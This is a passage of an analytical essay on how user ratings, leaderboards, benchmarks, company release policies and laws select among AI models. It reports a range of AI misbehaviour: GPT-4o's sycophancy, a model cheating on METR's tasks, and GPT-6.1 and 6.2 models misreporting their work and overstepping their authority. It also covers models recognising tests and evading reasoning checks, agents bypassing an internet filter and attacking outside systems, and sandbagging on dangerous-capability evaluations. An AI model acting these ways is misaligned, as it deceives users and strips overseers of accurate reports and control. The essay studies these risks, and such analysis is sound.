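Selection can eventually correct such an error if some lineages already behave correctly, but it works slowly when the evaluator's target is nearly correct. Suppose the best behaviour is to take some action 60% of the time and the target is 55%. A correct lineage that starts at one ten-thousandth the size of its rival would take roughly 1,800 generations to catch up. If the target were 40%, it would take about 114. A small mistake in an evaluation may therefore last much longer than a large one, though it also does less harm in each generation.

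### Developers, institutions and missing data

The model also has no developers, although Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the organisations that build and deploy AI affect selection. A company has a financial reason to restore a failed product. It might restore a flattering assistant before a candid one because the flattering one has more subscribers. In the model, this would count as poor targeting, even if most of the public wanted the candid assistant back. The company could also retrain its whole product line after a scandal and change the aligned share in a single cycle, much faster than selection could.

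The model represents institutions only as a few numbers, such as targeting accuracy, the size of rewards, restoration capacity, the penalty and the error rate. Some of these change with the populations, but no one in the model can pass a law, replace a test or organise a lobby. The penalty analysis also leaves out shared failures, so it doesn't show how penalties and insurance would work together. For instance, a moderate penalty might be enough when aligned variants also receive more help after failures.

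Nobody has estimated the numbers from data. Lo and Zhao say that no record exists of failures that eliminate every unrestored instance, the kind whose probability p measures. The results also depend on how a cycle is defined. If a failure has a 2% chance of occurring in a year and companies run four cycles a year, p is about 0.005 per cycle. With c still at 0.10, the largest aligned share that insurance can support falls from 20% with one cycle a year to 5% with four, even though failures are no rarer.

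To see how much depends on such choices, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameter values from broad ranges, with no rewards and no autonomous restoration. The aligned share exceeded the level people needed in 2.4% of combinations, assuming no limit on AI's influence. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal successors raised this to 36.4%. Making failures more frequent, targeting more accurate, helping less burdensome and the required share lower together raised it to 99.7%, even without rewards. These percentages mostly reflect the ranges chosen, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading them as probabilities. Narrowing the ranges would require records of which AI systems operators restored after real failures, how those systems had behaved beforehand, and whether their behaviour affected the decision.

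## What user approval, sales and public rankings have favoured

Companies collect ratings and sales figures every day, and some of what these have favoured is now public. In March 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, that consumers, at least, select for fairly harmless models. He reasons that if he prefers an OpenAI model to one by the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI earns more and makes more of what is selling. His choice may also influence other people and help pay for the infrastructure around the model. If the model pleases him, he buys the next one. Cowen expects this to favour usefulness and also sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and he thinks both have already appeared.

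Cowen contrasts this with the choice of a mate, where some women may prefer men who sleep around. These men are bad for the women, but the preference survives because the women's sons may sleep around too and spread their mothers' genes widely. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI. His main exception is the military, which he thinks values obedience to an extreme degree and will pay for models that follow even bad orders. The danger would then come from the people who give the orders, and a large consumer market might be a useful counterweight. He offers no data on what armies buy, so this part of the argument is conjecture.

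The part about consumers is most convincing when the people who buy a model are also the people it affects, and when they can tell what is good for them. It also assumes that buyers don't get their tastes from the product, as the users who grew used to praise did. If they do, a trait and the taste for it could spread together, much as in Cowen's example of the unfaithful men.

### Models trained to win customers, voters and likes

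When a company buys an AI model to sell things, shoppers read what the model writes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches from a product's Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, each a different character played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read both pitches, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In another version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

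They did the same with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and with social media posts based on news articles. In all three tasks, the model was told to stay faithful to its source.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Two equally persuasive models would each win half the choices. GPT-4o checked all the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

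| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Harm | Rate in original | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
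| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou call the invented figures disinformation. They checked for any number or quantity that was not in the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article gave at least 78. The share of campaign statements containing populist phrases rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

The abstract gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in 1,024. The abstract sets this 14% beside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harm.

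El and Zou measured five kinds of harm in two models, and harm increased in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more likes but contained fewer invented figures. In a second experiment, El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models did at least as well with this audience on average, and misrepresentation and populism again rose by nearly a fifth. But invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The audience evidently affects which harms increase when models get better at winning.

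Some of the increase may come from the fine-tuning itself, rather than from selection, if training made the model less accurate. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 40% while its sales barely changed. El and Zou could have tested for this effect by training another copy on pitches chosen at random.

The simulated customers read the pitches but never received the products. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the original description did not mention. A real buyer could return the case or write a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. Some of the simulated customers were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One model simulated them all, so they may have favoured the same kinds of writing.

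They tested one of the trained models on 38 people, who compared its product descriptions with the original Llama's and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is decent evidence that the simulation predicted which text people find persuasive. It doesn't show whether they would have stayed persuaded, because the participants never received the products either. The experiment also has no companies that gain or lose market share, so it doesn't test El and Zou's warning of a race to the bottom.

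Still, the result widens Cowen's exception for military buyers to include anyone who uses a model on other people, since a seller can profit from a misleading pitch while the shopper bears the cost. Cowen also blames the humans who give bad orders, but these models misrepresented products despite being told to be faithful. One rule did limit the experiment, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election task for GPT-4o mini, though it accepted the sales and social media ones.

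### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Consumers can also favour a model trait that is bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update led GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

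This resembles cutting the audit weight in the example of the two assistants. OpenAI gives no figures for the weights, so outsiders can't calculate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The company calls its explanation an early assessment.

The update passed its standard tests before release. It also did well in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

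The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because one of their measures was thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. Any flattery that this training had added would look like an improvement. The expert testers' doubts were valuable because they didn't come from those ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

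OpenAI changed its rules for releasing models as well as the proxy it trains on. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release on testers' judgement alone, even if the A/B tests look good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early.

Cowen could cite this case as partial support for his view. He expects the market to favour some sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, partly because of feedback from users. But users' ratings of single answers had favoured the update, and the problem was caught quickly because the flattery was obvious. A trait that pleased users just as much but took a year to cause trouble would have passed the same tests and could have stayed in use much longer.

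### Users who brought a model back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recalls that some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing people even without the April update. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

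OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use it through the company's API.

In this case a deployed model influenced the institution, because users who liked the model changed the company's decision about which models to keep. The exemption lasted only about six months, but their influence on later models may last longer. OpenAI says the users' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with changes to personality, a choice of styles such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

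GPT-4o's share of use fell almost to zero, while OpenAI deliberately gave its successors some of the traits that people had liked in it. Warmth and flattery could easily increase together, but OpenAI's announcement includes no measurements of either, so it doesn't show whether the successors also flatter users more.

The 0.1% figure is also a weak measure of how many people wanted the old model, because GPT-4o had returned only for paying subscribers, who had to select it. If one user in twenty could choose it, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could.

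This case comes closest to the mechanism that Cowen thinks is missing from the AI market. People used a warm model, grew fond of it and then asked for warm successors. But users would also have asked for warm successors if the model had changed nobody's taste and those who already liked warmth had stayed with it longest. To tell which happened, researchers would have to measure the same users' preferences before and after months of use.

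### The best of many private variants

Developers also use public rankings to choose among variants. The best known comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can submit a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over a rival wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

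*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that some companies tested many versions privately and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical models, and each score equals the model's true strength plus independent noise that follows a bell curve. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one score is less than x standard deviations above the truth. The chance that all ten are below that level is Φ(x)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, which happens at x = 1.50. The best of the ten is therefore more than 1.5 standard deviations too high half of the time. The average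 is a little higher, because very lucky scores pull it up:

∫ 10x φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. With two variants, the average inflation is 0.56 standard deviations. With 27, it is about 2.0.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. If these are the usual 95% ranges, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 to 11 points, and the best of ten copies would score about 16 points too high on average.

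Arena, as the operator now calls itself, disputes much of the study and points out that the two scores are within each other's margin of error. That is true, but a company exploits such errors when it publishes only the highest of several scores. Arena itself estimates that scores are inflated by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 equally good variants is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, so Arena's estimate implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Quadrupling the votes halves the noise, so the two sides' figures are compatible if the Aya models received fewer votes.

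Arena has a better case against the study's simulation, in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. This gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and Singh and colleagues chose that spread themselves. Elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which would require a much smaller spread. Both sides also have an interest in the result, since many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product.

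Arena adds that the inflation disappears as new people vote. Any real advantage remains. Suppose that the variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten then scores about 17 points above the average variant. True differences account for 80% of the variance in scores, which corresponds to a heritability of 0.8 in the breeder's equation. About 14 of the 17 points are therefore real, and the other 3 disappear with new votes.

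The 14 points that remain measure how much voters like the answers. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". But OpenAI had also optimised for its users' preferences in April 2025. A vote after one exchange doesn't record whether the advice worked, so private testing can select for charm as well as quality.

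Access to the site's data may strengthen this selection. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other examples. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain in live voting. The experiment still supports the view that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

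### How the ranking changed its rules

A model family may gain a reputation from a variant other than the one people end up using. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the public ranking run by what was then called LMArena. Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and it was not the one developers were downloading. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena added the publicly available version to the site separately and promised to update its policies.

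By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to label a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the model after its release, which deals with the inflation from lucky scores. The policy also gave models with higher scores more contests. Companies can collect the questions that users ask their models, so a high score brought a company more data, which could help its next model score higher. Singh and colleagues had found that some Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while models from the start-up Reka never took part in more than 3.3%.

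The rules Arena published on 30 April 2026 weaken this loop. Public models now typically have an equal chance of appearing, although Arena can still show new and leading models more often. A company that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena removes the score if the two versions differ or if the company withdraws access within 30 days.

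Arena still lets companies test several private variants and gives them the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three, but the 2026 rules do neither. The rules correct for the part of a score that comes from luck, but companies can still select the variants that voters like.

### Replacing worn-out benchmarks

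Benchmarks with fixed questions don't depend on voters' tastes, but models can learn the answers. SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well models fix real faults from public software projects, using the projects' own tests to check the repairs. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and in August 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon reported scores on it with most major releases.

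OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. Engineers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that were not part of the problem. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass none of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

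Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or descriptions, which suggests that this material was in their training data. So higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

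OpenAI recommended a successor called SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that roughly 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems were broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the problems were sound, the leading model must have passed some broken ones, which was possible because some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs. A broken problem can penalise a correct answer or reward a poor one, and it isn't clear from the total score which happened more often.

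SWE-bench Pro had many of the first benchmark's faults because it had a similar origin. Both took problems and tests from the records of software projects, where programmers had written them for each other and could discuss anything unclear. New questions alone did not fix the marking, much as they did not help in Eicher's simulation. SWE-bench Pro did have less leakage, since no model in OpenAI's check reproduced a complete repair word for word.

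OpenAI also used AI agents to inspect the problems in SWE-bench Pro, and a researcher then decided which were broken. This process flagged 200 problems, while human engineers flagged 249. The agents were cheaper and mostly found the same faults, but they missed many cases where lenient tests let weak answers through. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems, and the agents in 4.1%. Developers who rely on AI to maintain their tests may therefore be slower to notice lenient ones.

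OpenAI makes some of the models that these benchmarks rank, so independent audits would be useful. It did publish examples that others can check, and it retracted its own advice. The accuracy of such tests matters more when a company's safety policy or a law depends on them.

### One model with three scores

A score can also depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI required that its own communications and legal staff approve METR's report before publication.

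METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model succeeded by cheating. R&D World reports that Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours under that rule. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the figure exceeded 270 hours. When METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

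The figures differ so much because METR estimates the horizon from a curve that relates success to task length. If a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 55% of eight-hour tasks, a logistic curve crosses 50% at about 10 hours. If a different counting rule raises the eight-hour success rate to 75%, the curve crosses 50% at 64 hours. Rescoring one in five of the eight-hour tasks therefore multiplies the estimate by about six. METR's longest tasks take about a day, so a figure of 270 hours is little more than evidence that the model passed most of the long tasks under that rule.

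The choice of rule also affects Sol's ranking. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. A buyer who counted every passed test would prefer Sol, and a developer who trained on such a count would select for cheating. METR's usual rule removes the advantage Sol gains from cheating, but only where METR detects it.

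### Whether a better rank brings more users

A ranking selects among AI models only if a better rank changes what people use or what developers build next. Developers do respond to rankings, as Meta's 27 private variants show. The effect on users is much less certain. Singh and colleagues write that Chatbot Arena has enormous influence on the media, the industry and academic research, but they don't measure whether a higher rank brings a model more customers. Arena's reply doesn't measure this either, and OpenAI's audits examine the benchmarks' accuracy, not who relies on them.

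To test whether a high rank attracts users, researchers could look for pairs of open models that later proved equally strong but whose first published scores differed by luck, as the scores of the two Aya copies did. If the models with the luckier scores then gained more downloads, the ranking would be a likely cause. A simple comparison of rank and popularity would not show this, because a better model would probably have both a higher rank and more users even if nobody looked at the ranking. Hugging Face's download counts and past Arena scores might be enough for such a study of open models, but a study of closed models would need the companies' own figures.

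The result would also give a value for selection strength, which has only been assumed in the examples so far. If a lucky lead of 17 points raised a model's downloads by 3% relative to its twin, a lead of 100 points would raise them by about 19% at the same rate. If the lucky lead had no effect on downloads, developers might be competing for a rank that matters mainly to other developers.

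## How company safety policies and laws have changed which models are released

Rankings can only influence which of the available models people use. Release rules determine which models are available, so they can have a much larger effect than a few points on a leaderboard. In 2026 OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to sell because of its own standards, and Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of the largest AI developers. OpenAI's decision is better evidence that such rules change which models are released, because most of the Illinois law has yet to take effect.

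### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. The model sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

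NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The two changes could be connected, since training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles might also teach it to get past the limits of its authority. That would be a side effect of selection, like the dairy cows' loss of fertility. OpenAI has not shown that this happened. A company that measured only how many hard tasks the model finished might well have released it.

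OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Commercial pressure mostly favored release, because Anthropic launched a new model on the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. So OpenAI most likely shelved the model because of the test results, fear of legal and political trouble, or both.

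OpenAI's release of a cheaper model from the same generation is slight evidence that test results led it to withhold the other model. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol for $2 per million input tokens (pieces of words), according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If OpenAI had wanted to avoid launches in general, it would have had a reason to withhold Sol as well. But a model for everyday work may attract less scrutiny, so the comparison doesn't rule out the other explanations. If OpenAI announced its pass marks before testing and published the scores afterwards, outsiders could check whether the scores determined which models it released.

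### What replaced it

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which was never released to the public. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI had planned to keep the shelved model's base and train it further for later GPT-6 versions. The GPT-6.2 models may therefore be built on that base.

One of its faults may have persisted too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of long tasks done by agents. However, they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, an agent might summarise nine of ten files and not mention that it couldn't open the tenth.

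Omitting obstacles resembles the inaccurate reporting for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison is between GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra, though, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 might omit obstacles far less often than GPT-6.1 did but still more often than GPT-6.

A release standard that only compares each model with the last one can let a fault grow. Suppose a company accepts a new model as long as a fault is no more than 10% more common than in its predecessor. If the fault starts in 2% of reports, it could reach 3.9% after seven releases that each meet the standard. A fixed limit of 2.5% would stop the third release. It isn't clear from OpenAI's decisions which kind of standard it uses, but it has been willing to release a model that is worse than its predecessor on at least one measure of honesty.

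OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested. In some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its written reasoning. Thezvi argues that equal alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. An invented example shows why he might be right. Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 1% of the tests it recognises as tests and in 5% of the others. If it recognises half of them, its measured rate is 3%. If its successor recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 1.8%, although both models would overstep 5% of the time in ordinary use. Nobody has measured these rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the size of the effect is unknown. Thezvi also suspects that the model recognised some biology tests as evaluations and did worse than it could, deliberately or not, but he offers this only as the explanation that best fits mixed results.

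The seven-week delay doesn't seem to have weakened OpenAI's position. In the company's own results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in several steps, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price of input and output by 20%. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers, and OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A fault that took a year to fix while a competitor took OpenAI's customers would be a harder test of its standards.

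### One set of weights with different permissions

A release rule can also restrict what a model will do for different users. Based on its tests, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety policy, which ties safeguards to measured capabilities. OpenAI released them anyway, but planned at launch that only a small group with separate approval would get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. After finding that the models had become easier to trick, it also made them refuse high-risk requests more strictly.

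The two versions are different variants even if their weights are identical. The rule lets the cautious variant spread widely and keeps the permissive one rare. It also lets the lineage grow, which suits the company because it would earn nothing from a model it refused to sell. Either public safety or revenue would be enough to explain this arrangement.

How well the restriction works depends on how often ordinary users bypass it. If 1,000 approved people have the permissive version and 100 million have the cautious one, a trick that works for one ordinary user in 100,000 gives another 1,000 people similar help. Estimating how far the restricted behaviour has spread therefore requires measuring how often the cautious version's refusals fail, as well as counting approved users.

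### Incidents that led to new rules

OpenAI changed several of its rules after its own models caused security incidents. In July 2026, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Investigators later found that agents had used similar methods to reach systems run by the United Nations and the Australian government. Another agent got round an internet filter during training and used a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and introduced software meant to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

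The company also built a test that gives a model an impossible or corrupted task, to see whether the model stops and asks for help or exceeds its authority. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Weeks later, the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for failing to stay within scope. It isn't clear whether the new test caught the problem, but the order of events fits a loop in which one model's behaviour changes the tests its successors must pass.

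Some of these changes might have come without the attack, because OpenAI's policy calls for stricter controls as models become more capable, and its models were becoming more capable. The attack more convincingly explains the specific measures. A general concern about capability would not by itself lead a company to cut the internet connection during training or test how agents respond to impossible tasks.

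The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's tests and had no customers, so they influenced the rules through the damage they did and the attention it attracted rather than through a large share of public use. By contrast, OpenAI briefly brought back GPT-4o in 2025 in response to paying users who liked the model. In the equation for H, the strictness of rules, a single serious incident may therefore matter more than months of growth in a variant's share.

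Tests can influence laws before any such incident. In May 2026, Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI testified to Illinois legislators on Senate Bill 315, which covers the largest AI developers. He said three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). The companies' own results had become an argument for regulating them. Companies that expect their results to be used this way have a reason to publish less, so a law that requires publication can preserve evidence for later laws.

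The models' abilities were only one reason for the Illinois bill. California and New York had passed similar laws in late 2025, and Illinois legislators said they were acting because the federal government had not. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so the attack did not influence its passage.

### The audit law in Illinois

The Illinois law copied much from the two earlier laws and added annual independent audits. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* calls this the first such requirement in the United States. Laws, like models, can therefore pass on traits with changes. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to the audit requirement partly because it could disrupt the common standard that the companies wanted across states.

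The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these larger developers must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them and considers the results when deciding whether to release a model. An outside auditor must check its compliance every year. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a controlled test, to evade oversight in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

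As of December 2026, none of these duties applied yet. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the requirement for annual disclosure statements and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk take effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties, including the audits, take effect a year later. So the law could have affected releases in 2026 only if companies were preparing for it. Nothing OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company was doing so.

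Even after 2028, the law may affect releases only indirectly, because it requires companies to have thresholds but doesn't set a score that every model must reach. The state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. A company with revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in about two and a half hours, so a single fine would cost it much less than a long delay. Several violations would cost more, and a damaging audit could also drive away customers or lead to further investigation.

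### Computing power as a legal threshold

A limit of 10²⁶ operations uses training effort as a proxy for danger. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the Illinois threshold. With 40 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ and is above it. A developer can make this calculation before training begins, and the model can't change the result by answering questions badly.

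The calculation doesn't measure what the model can do. A distilled model with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of the limit, yet it may inherit some of a much larger teacher's abilities. A company that trained only such models would not be covered by this measure unless regulators added the teacher's training to the total. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues also point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that improvements made after the main training run can add capabilities with less computing power. A fixed limit will therefore miss increasingly capable models, and it gives developers near the limit a reason to prefer methods that keep them below it.

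### Benchmarks that trigger duties

Regulators can measure abilities more directly with benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act uses them, alongside training compute, to identify general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their high-impact capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Benchmarks are also meant to inform the Act's requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre but don't speak for the Commission, reviewed about 110 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks. They conclude that benchmarks can't be the only source, or even the main source, of the assurance policymakers want.

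Although a high score on a public leaderboard attracts customers, regulation can impose extra duties on a developer whose model scores high on a test of dangerous capabilities. The developer then gains from *sandbagging*, which means deliberately getting a model to do worse than it can. Eriksson and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones. The researchers could also fine-tune models to hit a particular score.

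Even without sandbagging, a developer could exploit chance. Suppose a law covers models that score at least 80, and a model's true score is 84 with random variation of 3 points (one standard deviation) from run to run. A single run has about a 9% chance of falling below 80. If the developer can run the test five times and report the lowest result, the chance is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%.

This is the reverse of publishing the best of many scores on Chatbot Arena. A regulator can prevent it by requiring companies to report every result or by running the test itself. But existing benchmarks often give little help. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance.

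A benchmark may also measure something other than what the law addresses. One medical image classifier was good at finding collapsed lungs, but it was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Some safety benchmarks have a similar problem, because scores on them rise with general ability. A regulator who favoured high scores on such a test would partly be selecting for more capable models, whether or not they were safer.

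The review can't show how common these faults are, because Eriksson and colleagues looked for publications that criticise benchmarks and excluded those that mainly propose new ones. They also left an assessment of possible remedies for later work. A few of the faults are serious enough to matter in law, even if most benchmarks don't have them.

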